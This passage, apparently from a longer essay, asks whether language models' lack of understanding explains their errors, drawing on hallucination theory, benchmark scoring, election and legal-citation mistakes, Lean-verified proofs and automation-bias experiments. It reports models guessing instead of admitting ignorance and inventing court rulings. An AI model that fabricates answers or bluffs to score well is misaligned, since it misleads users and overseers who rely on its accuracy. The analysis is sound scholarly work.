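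"ChatGPT is bullshit" accepts that ChatGPT may be right more often than chance, because a true sentence can be a likely way to continue a text. The paper calls ChatGPT's output bullshit even when it is right, so the label describes how the text is produced and doesn't imply an error rate.

Indifference to the truth is a good reason to be careful with a person, because people who care about being right check what they say. But a thermometer has no concern for the truth either, and its readings are right because its manufacturer cared and adjusted it. Hicks, Humphries and Slater wouldn't call a thermometer a bullshitter, since it doesn't produce text that looks like somebody's assertion. For a user, the useful part of their argument is about what the makers selected for.

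Whether output can be trusted varies by subject. A program can check a model's sums or code during training, so that a convincing wrong answer gets no reward, but when people rate the answers, a wrong answer that fools them does as well as a right one. In slides from 2024, Bender describes chatbots as designed to output text that is plausible and likely to get high scores from human raters. That is a real danger with obscure history, where a rater may not know the answer or have time to look it up, but a much weaker reason to doubt a multiplication.

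### Will the next answer be right too?

Understanding also matters because past success may not continue. Suppose two students each get 80 out of 100 practice questions right. One has learned how to solve the problems, and the other has memorised 80 answers. If the teacher changes the numbers, only the first will do well.

A track record is a guide to new cases only if whatever produced it also operates in those cases. With people, that is usually understanding. A sceptic can therefore accept that a chatbot has done well so far and still ask why we should expect it to continue. This worry is serious because GPT-3 got every two-digit sum right but got most five-digit sums wrong, and the network that predicted orbits almost perfectly was poor at working out the forces behind them.

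However, a system can also keep succeeding for reasons other than understanding. A calculator will get the next sum right because of how its circuits work. An insurer can predict fairly well how many of its customers will die next year without understanding any of them, as long as next year's customers are like this year's.

Random sampling can estimate how often a chatbot is right without any information about how it works. If somebody picks 100 questions at random from a large collection and the chatbot gets 80 right, its score on the whole collection is probably between about 71% and 87%. But this estimate applies only to that collection and to the version of the chatbot that took the test. Users constantly ask questions that are in no such collection, and the sceptic can still ask whether the chatbot's answers to those can be trusted.

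The answer depends on which kind of understanding is missing. A lack of understanding in Searle's sense doesn't make output less trustworthy, because the room and the native speaker will always give equally good answers, although only the speaker understands. Understanding in the functional sense is what the student who learned the method has. A chatbot without it will let its users down on unfamiliar questions, but researchers discover this by asking it such questions and counting the mistakes. The argument is therefore a good reason to test chatbots on varied questions, but not a reason to skip the tests and infer from the Chinese room that the answers will be bad.

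### Where false answers come from

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation of false answers that doesn't mention understanding. They asked one model for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong, since his birthday is in autumn.

They trace such answers partly to the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Imagine a program that has to sort plausible statements into valid and false ones. One can use any language model for this by counting a statement as valid if the model gives it a high enough probability. Kalai and his co-authors prove that

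err ≥ 2 × err_sort − |V|/|E| − δ.

Here err is how often the model generates false statements, and err_sort is how often it sorts statements wrongly. |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and false statements, and δ measures how far the model's probabilities differ from the training data at the chosen cut-off. For birthdays the last two terms are small, because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones, and learning to predict text pushes δ towards zero. A model that can't distinguish real birthdays from false ones will therefore generate many false ones, even if every sentence it learned from was true.

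Two years earlier, Bender (2023) had similarly concluded in *ChatGPT in a Medical Setting* that even "clean" training data wouldn't produce a system whose output is always accurate. The theorem supports her conclusion for this stage of training.

The theory also predicts which facts models are likely to get wrong. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the version published in *Nature*, gives the example of birthdays that appear only once in the training data, perhaps in an obituary. If 20% of birthday facts appear only once, a model that has just finished this first stage should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Models rarely get the capitals of countries wrong, because those appear often. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who used the share of things seen once in a sample to estimate how much remained unseen.

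A lack of grounding doesn't explain this pattern. "Canberra" is no more connected with the physical world than somebody's birthday, so Bender and Koller's argument gives no reason to expect a model to do better with one than the other. A person with every sense and perfect English couldn't work out a stranger's birthday either, but would normally admit to not knowing.

Kalai and his colleagues think models often don't admit that they don't know an answer because of how developers score them. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 30% chance of being right can expect 0.3 points from a guess and none from admitting ignorance. Of ten popular tests they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the other gave only partial credit. On a test of obscure facts called SimpleQA, OpenAI's o4-mini scored slightly higher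 than the company's GPT-5-mini. But o4-mini answered almost everything and got more than three-quarters of the questions wrong, whereas GPT-5-mini often declined to answer and made far fewer mistakes.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes telling the model the penalty for a wrong answer. A right answer earns 1 point and "I don't know" earns 0. If the model should answer only when its chance of being right is above t, a wrong answer should lose t/(1 − t) points. When t is 75%, the penalty is 3 points. A guess with a 30% chance of being right is then worth 0.3 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8 points on average, so "I don't know" is the better answer.

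*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* also tested a simple check, in which a model answered each SimpleQA question twice, was asked whether its two answers agreed, and had its answer discarded if they didn't. For Google's Gemini 3 Pro, the reported scores imply that wrong answers fell from about 28% of the questions to about 9%, while right answers fell from 71% to 61%. When the model did answer, it was right about 87% of the time instead of 72%. The check made its answers more reliable without giving it any more understanding. But it also lowered the model's accuracy score, which is the share of all questions answered correctly, so a developer who wants to top a leaderboard might not use it.

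This check catches only mistakes that vary from one attempt to the next. A model that has learned a popular myth may repeat it both times.

Kalai and his colleagues also point out that somebody could easily build a system that never outputs a falsehood. It would answer a fixed set of questions from a database, do sums with a calculator, and otherwise print "I don't know". It would be of little use for most questions, but its output, like a pocket calculator's, could be trusted even though it didn't understand the words it printed.

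A critic could object that their mathematics leaves out truth. *Innovation* (2026) explains that in the 2024 framework by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, on which the later work builds, a fact is a statement that the source documents could contain. By this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates if it produces a statement that isn't in Wikipedia, but it can repeat Wikipedia's errors without hallucinating. The 2025 version avoids this only by assuming that the training data contain no errors. Bender could fairly say that she would expect this of a system that learns from text.

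The objection is right about the limits of the theory, but it doesn't restore the link between understanding and trust. People who disagree about whether models understand can all use the theory to predict that models will get one-off facts wrong more often than common ones. Kalai and his colleagues compare models to students who bluff in exams, and students bluff even when they understand the question.

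The *Nature* version goes beyond the evidence when it concludes that false answers result from training and scoring "rather than an inherent LLM deficiency". Three of the four researchers were at OpenAI when they did the work, and the company would like such errors to be fixable. Their experiment shows that one check reduces wrong answers and that the usual scoring discourages its use, but not that better scoring would eliminate them. The researchers told all four models they tested that "I don't know" would earn 75% of the credit for a right answer, which creates the same incentive as a 3-point penalty for mistakes. The models still answered so many questions wrongly that they would have scored higher by saying "I don't know" every time.

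### When Bender would allow it

In *ChatGP-why*, Bender (2023) also sets out conditions under which people could reasonably use generated text. Either only the form of the language must matter, or somebody must be able to check the content thoroughly and efficiently. Fluency must not mislead anyone, people must be able to find and filter out bias, and the task must not require originality. Bender also requires that the developers treated their workers fairly and did not steal the data, but these ethical conditions don't affect whether an answer is true.

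Some uses might pass, such as conversation practice for language learners, characters in games, help with short pieces of writing, and searches of the "What's that called?" kind. Answers to these searches are hard to find but easy to check. Someone who can't remember the word for the plastic tip of a shoelace can look up "aglet" in a dictionary once the chatbot suggests it. Bender still asks whether such uses justify their environmental and social harm.

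She adds that, for safe use, developers should document the training data, somebody should test the software thoroughly for its intended purpose, the version shouldn't change without users knowing, and a person or organisation should be accountable for the content. We expect testing and a stable version from any instrument, such as a thermometer, but we usually expect accountability only from people, such as witnesses.

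In her medical lecture, Bender applied the criteria to particular jobs. These are some of her verdicts on accuracy:

| Use | Who reads the output | Can they check it? | Do they have time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcribing speech | Medical staff | Yes | Perhaps |
| Writing discharge summaries | Medical staff | Yes | Perhaps |
| Describing test results | Medical staff | Yes | No |
| Translation | Medical staff | No | No |
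| Answering medical questions | Patients | No | Not rated |
| Searching a vetted database | Patients | Yes | Not rated |

The criteria in the table don't depend on whether the model understands medicine. Describing test results fails them because doctors are too busy to check the descriptions, and answering patients' questions fails them because patients don't know enough to check the answers. By these criteria, a hospital could make a use acceptable by giving its staff more time to check the output, without changing the model.

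The criteria may be too strict in one respect. Bender wants somebody to check the content of each output, but nurses don't check each thermometer reading, because earlier tests have shown that the thermometer is reliable. Whether testing in advance can replace checking every answer depends on how good the system is at the particular job and how much harm a mistake would do. Advance testing could well be enough for transcribing a routine appointment but not for calculating a child's dose.

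Bender has replied to this kind of suggestion, in slides from 2024, that a search chatbot that is right 95% of the time is arguably more dangerous than one that is right 50% of the time. That can be true. Suppose people check every answer from the worse system and catch all its mistakes, but check only one in five from the better one. Out of 100 answers, the better system gives 5 wrong ones, and people act on 4 of them. But the danger then comes from how people use the system, and would be the same with a human adviser who was right 95% of the time. The example also leaves out what people gain from the 95 right answers and the time they save by checking less.

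She also argues that even a search chatbot that was always right would be a bad way to find information. Harvey Mudd College's *2024 Bruce J. Nelson Distinguished Speaker Series* (2024) keeps this separate from her complaint that chatbots are unreliable. Her example is a search for how to treat club foot. A list of results lets readers see whether advice comes from a hospital or a page about herbs, compare the two, and perhaps realise that they should have asked something else. A single answer doesn't let them do any of this. That is a good reason to want links to sources, which many chatbots now supply, but it can't be a reason to disbelieve the answer, because her argument assumes the chatbot is always right.

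## What measured reliability and user behaviour show

If a lack of understanding explained when chatbots go wrong, it should help people decide which chatbots to doubt, and on which subjects. Bender says the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all manipulate only form. Yet in tests from autumn 2026, these models behaved very differently when they didn't know an answer.

### Guessing when they don't know

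The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs a quiz on difficult facts called AA-Omniscience. At its launch, Artificial Analysis (2025) described 6,000 questions on 42 topics, with a scoring system that penalises a wrong answer but not an admission of ignorance. The firm also publishes a "hallucination rate", which Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines as

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partly right answers + questions not attempted).

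These are its figures for four leading models in October and November 2026:

| Model | Developer | Effort setting | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | Maximum | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | Maximum | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | High | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | High | 4% |

The first row covers only the questions Astra didn't answer correctly. It gave a wrong answer to 59% of them, and for most of the rest it admitted that it didn't know. Because the formula leaves out every question Astra got right, 59% is not the share of all its answers that were wrong.

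One can work out the overall error rate for two of the models, because Artificial Analysis also publishes a net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. If a is the share of right answers and h is the hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers is h(1 − a), and the net score is a − h(1 − a). Claude Opus 5.5 had a net score of 48, so a − 0.5(1 − a) = 0.48, which gives a ≈ 0.65. The same calculation for Gemini 4 Carbon, with a net score of 54, gives a ≈ 0.59.

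| Out of 100 questions | Right | Wrong | Partly right or not attempted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 65 | about 17 | about 17 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | about 59 | about 5 | about 37 |

Opus knew more, but it also gave nearly four times as many wrong answers. Somebody who can check each answer in a minute might prefer Opus. Somebody who can't check would probably do better with Carbon, since about 93% of its definite answers were right, compared with 79% for Opus. (These questions are deliberately hard, so neither model would be wrong nearly as often about everyday facts.)

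The argument that language models don't understand applies equally to all four models, so it can't explain why Argon guesses about one-fifteenth as often as Astra. A defender could reply that the argument was only meant to show that every such model will sometimes produce falsehoods. The figures are consistent with that claim, but it doesn't help anyone choose between the models.

Argon's 4% hallucination rate isn't evidence that it understands more than the others, either, because a program that printed "I don't know" every time would have a rate of zero.

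What developers reward seems to explain the rate better than understanding does, as Kalai and his colleagues argued. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the rate had fallen from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy. Both are language models from the same company, so the drop came from something a company can change between one model and the next. The rate was slightly higher, at 59%, for GPT-6.2 Astra in November, though Artificial Analysis had removed some of the easier questions in the meantime.

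These rates also depend heavily on the test. Fortune (2026) found that OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2%, which OpenAI lowered to 2% within hours. Artificial Analysis measured 51% for the same model. Both companies' figures are called hallucination rates, but a reader can't interpret either without knowing what questions the testers asked and which denominator they used.

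### Deadlines and polling places

Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a study of how seven chatbots and AI search tools answered voters' questions. The researchers used Google's autocomplete suggestions, word for word, as their questions. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports that 13.9% of the answers given in October about how to vote contained at least one false or outdated statement. In 5.9% of answers, the mistake could have led a voter to miss a deadline, turn up on the wrong day or skip a required step.

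Claude did worst, with false or outdated information in about a third of its answers about how to vote, compared with a quarter for Copilot and a tenth for ChatGPT. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots' Voting Errors Before Midterms* (2026), which summarises a story by the broadcaster NPR, gives an example in which Claude's registration deadlines for a Michigan district were later than the real ones. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings. Anthropic told NPR that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, but the nonprofit said it got comparable results from the web version.

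States United's *AI and Elections* explains these mistakes simply, by noting that the rules differ between states and thousands of local jurisdictions and change with every election. A model can easily pick up the rule for the wrong place or year. Bender and Koller's argument doesn't predict these mistakes, because a registration deadline is a date that a government website usually states.

Bad sources also cause errors. In *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, Schaul and Duncan (The Washington Post, 2026) analysed more than 3,000 guides that six chatbots produced for addresses in every US county. ChatGPT listed a Senate race in Missouri that wasn't taking place. The chatbots often went wrong because they cited websites with false information, some of which also appeared to be AI-generated. A person with perfect English who trusted the same websites would have made the same mistakes.

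Here too, the results vary with the questions. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that in a May test, nearly 36% of four chatbots' answers about elections contained a factual error. But when NPR and the ratings company NewsGuard tested chatbots with false stories spread by foreign governments, the chatbots mostly rejected them. According to Michigan Public's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), they exposed users to fewer uncorrected falsehoods than traditional search engines did, although the AI summaries above search results did worse.

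So 14% is not a general error rate for chatbots, even for politics. The best model on one test also may not be the best on another. A Claude model, Fable 5.1, got the largest share of questions right on Artificial Analysis's quiz, while Claude did worst on voting.

### Diagnoses in a simulation

A Microsoft system did very well in a simulated version of medicine, which looks like a harder subject than voter registration. The system, MAI-DxO, directs a language model through a case. It starts with limited information about a patient, asks questions, orders tests and commits to a diagnosis. In a study Microsoft published in *Science* in October 2026, it reached the expected diagnosis in 83% of very difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for general physicians using reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians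 47%.

Journals publish cases like these because they are unusual, and a general physician would normally send such a patient to a specialist, so the 36% doesn't mean that a family doctor is wrong about two patients in three. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) points out that the study was a simulation and didn't establish whether any patient would be better off. Begeek's *DxO* (2026) adds that the results depended heavily on the underlying language model, and that the extra system around it helped less in emergency cases. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston to compare the system's recommendations with doctors' own.

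That hospital study matters more for trust than any further argument about understanding. In the simulation, the answer to each question arrives as clean text. A real patient may forget a symptom or describe it badly, and many patients have nothing seriously wrong with them. Bender and Koller could fairly say that a doctor at the bedside has information the system lacks. But the hospital can measure how much difference this makes to the diagnosis.

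### Rulings that no judge wrote

In 2023 two New York lawyers filed a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had made up, and a judge fined them. He wrote that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law,'" as Nadia Hicks (2026) recounts in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*. The researcher Damien Charlotin has since built a database of court decisions that deal with material made up by AI. It contained 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, according to Robert's (2026) *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*.

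The count is useful, but it can't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings people prepared with AI and the database misses fabrications that no court noticed. Charlotin himself doesn't think there are that many cases, all things considered. They also seem to be getting rarer, with 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in roughly the first eight weeks of the fourth. He attributes most of the decline to better models and tools. If he is right, developers reduced the problem before anyone settled whether the models understand law.

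Some legal research products still hallucinate even though they look up documents before they answer. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article that found hallucinations in 17% to 33% of their answers.

Hicks notes that most of the cases involve people representing themselves, who may not know where to look up a ruling. Professionals make the mistake too. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026), summarising a Guardian report, describes a £16 million dispute between two Nigerian oil companies in which a barrister relied on a ruling that AI had invented and attributed to a senior judge. The dispute was one of at least 25 cases in England and Wales in 2026 affected by undisclosed AI use or other problems with AI tools.

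A made-up ruling looks just like a real one, which is the danger that Bender and colleagues described in 2021. It is also among the easiest mistakes to catch, because a search of the court's records shows whether the ruling exists. The barrister did not do that search. New court rules mentioned by UNC Law Library require filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist.

### A proof that a program can check

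In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, which the mathematician Christopher Sogge proposed in 1991. The conjecture is about how sharply waves can focus. Yang (2026) explains in *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破* that waves may focus extremely strongly, but only briefly, so at a typical moment the focusing is much weaker than in the worst case. Larry Guth, Hong Wang and Ruixiang Zhang proved the conjecture in two dimensions in 2019. The new proof relies on a newly constructed auxiliary equation and covers every dimension.

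OpenAI obtained the proof on 18 October and had a version in Lean, a formal language for proofs, the next day. Mathematicians ordinarily check a proof by reading it for gaps, which can take months. In Lean, the author must write out every step, and a small program checks that each one follows from the definitions, axioms and earlier steps. The program rejects the proof if any step fails, so a reader doesn't have to trust whoever or whatever wrote it.

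Lean is about as close as real software comes to the man in Searle's room. It compares symbols according to rules, and nothing in it represents an actual wave. Yet Lean's acceptance of a proof is a far better reason to believe the theorem than the fluency of a written proof, or even a mathematician's general reputation. Anyone who thinks a machine without understanding can't produce credible text has to explain why mathematicians should believe Lean.

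Lean checks only the statement it is given, so people still have to confirm that this statement expresses the conjecture. In December, for example, OpenAI posted six papers about four-dimensional spaces that have the topology of a sphere but differ from the standard sphere in smooth structure, a subtler property. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains that Lean accepted a proof that one such space exists, which is enough to disprove a famous conjecture. The papers also claim that there are infinitely many, but Lean had not checked that broader result.

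The same distinction applies to OpenAI's earlier results, which the company released on 6 October and announced in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of 103 groups of these papers, marks the ones with a Lean version and repeats the company's warning that some of the others "could have issues". OpenAI also announced a result in mathematical physics alongside the local smoothing proof, but Lean had not checked it. Yang reports that experts, including a Nobel laureate, were reviewing the physics result.

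All these papers came from one company's models, so readers can't use a general verdict on whether language models understand to decide which papers need more checking. They can decide by looking for a Lean version of each paper.

The mathematics also fits badly with the idea that models do well only where they can repeat familiar text. Models did well on local smoothing in every dimension, although nobody had written down a proof, and badly on Michigan's registration deadlines, which officials had published. Bender and Koller could answer that mathematics is abstract and doesn't require anyone to recognise physical objects such as coconuts. That is true, but giving a registration deadline doesn't require it either, so it doesn't explain why the models did worse on the deadlines.

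### Longer explanations, more confidence

Readers of a Lean-checked proof know how it was verified, but most chatbot users have only the answer to go on. Bender and colleagues warned in 2021 that fluent text would mislead such users, and psychologists have since tested this.

The most direct test is *What large language models know and what people think they know* (2025), by Mark Steyvers of the University of California, Irvine, and his colleagues. They showed 301 people answers that GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o had given to multiple-choice and short-answer questions. Each answer came with the model's explanation, and the participants estimated how likely the answer was to be right. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's internal confidence, which they got from the probabilities it gave to its possible answers.

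People who read the explanations that models normally write overestimated how often the answers were right. They were also worse at telling right answers from wrong ones than the models' internal probabilities were, so those probabilities contained information about likely mistakes that didn't reach the reader.

Steyvers and his colleagues then varied the length of the explanations. People were more confident in answers with longer explanations, even though the extra length didn't make the answers more accurate. This is good evidence that readers respond to features of a text that are unrelated to its accuracy.

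*People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*, published in *NEJM AI* the same year, supports the same conclusion. Its 300 participants, who were not doctors, read medical answers from physicians and from an AI system. They couldn't reliably tell them apart, and they rated the AI answers that doctors had judged inaccurate about as highly as the physicians' answers.

### Doctors who receive wrong advice

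In a randomised trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues tested whether experts resist well-written mistakes. They recruited 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. For half the doctors, the recommendations were error-free. For the other half, the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six.

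The doctors given error-free advice scored 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 7 to 21. If the whole loss came from the three cases with errors, the doctors given flawed advice lost about 28 points on each.

The trial was small, and doctors may be more careful with real patients than with written cases. It shows that 20 hours of training wasn't enough to prevent the problem, but not that the training was useless, because there was no untrained group for comparison.

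Experts outside medicine have done no better. In a 2023 experiment with 758 management consultants, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues included a business problem designed so that GPT-4 would tend to get it wrong. About 84% of the consultants working without AI reached the right answer, compared with between 60% and 70% of those using GPT-4. The tool made consultants worse at a problem where its answers were often wrong, but other consultants in the experiment produced better and faster work with it on a different set of tasks.

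But these trials don't isolate the effect of fluent language, because nobody in them received the same bad advice in clumsy prose. People also follow machines that produce no prose. In a 2023 study by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside a rating, a category on a standard scale, that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced radiologists classified 82% of the mammograms correctly when the rating was right and 46% when it was wrong. The least experienced fell from 80% to 20%.

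Something other than fluency must have misled those radiologists, perhaps the machine's reputation or the effort of disagreeing with it. Fluency is therefore one of several causes of over-reliance. The evidence for its effect comes mainly from experiments like Steyvers's, which changed the text but kept the answer the same.

People also ignore correct answers from machines. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Andrew Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 people in Britain medical scenarios and asked them what might be wrong and where to seek help. The language models alone identified a relevant condition about 95% of the time. People using the models did so less than 35% of the time, no better than people who used whatever they would normally use at home. Some of those using the models left out important details when they typed, and some overlooked a correct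 suggestion in the reply.

Testing the models alone would not have revealed this result. The result also counts against the view that fluency is overwhelmingly persuasive, since the models' correct answers were presumably as fluent as their wrong ones.

### What made people more careful

Steyvers and his colleagues rewrote the explanations so that the wording matched the model's internal confidence, with phrases like "I am not sure" for low confidence. People's estimates then came closer to the models' real accuracy, and they became better at judging which answers were right. Such wording helps only if it follows a signal that distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. A chatbot that added "I may be wrong" to every answer would not help users decide which to check.

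The exact wording of a chatbot's doubt seems to matter. In a 2024 experiment with 404 people, Sunnie Kim and colleagues added expressions of doubt to a search assistant's answers to medical questions. "I'm not sure, but..." made people less likely to agree with the answers and improved their own accuracy. An impersonal version, "It's not clear, but...", had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant. This complicates Bender's advice that chatbots should not call themselves "I". She may be right that the word encourages people to imagine a mind, but here it also made them more careful.

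In a further experiment by Kim and colleagues in 2025, with 308 people, explanations made people rely more on answers, whether the answers were right or wrong. People relied less on wrong answers when there were links to sources or when the explanation contradicted itself. Unlike a confident explanation, a link lets readers check the answer against a source. This doesn't help much if the linked page is wrong, as it was for some of the Post's voter guides.

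None of these experiments varied the model's error rate over a long period, so they don't test Bender's suggestion that a more accurate search chatbot may be more dangerous.

### Which claim the experiments support

The experiments support the parrots paper's warning that fluency may increase automation bias, although people also defer to machines that don't write. They give some support to its claim that readers supply the coherence, since people were more confident in an answer when its explanation was longer, even though the explanation didn't make the answer more accurate.

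Measurements of reliability and user behaviour don't show whether a model's text has any meaning behind it, and the warning about automation bias doesn't depend on whether it does. In the trial in Pakistan, the researchers inserted the errors on purpose, so the errors didn't come from GPT-4o's failure to understand medicine. The doctors would have read the same words if a model that understood medicine perfectly had written the rest of the page.
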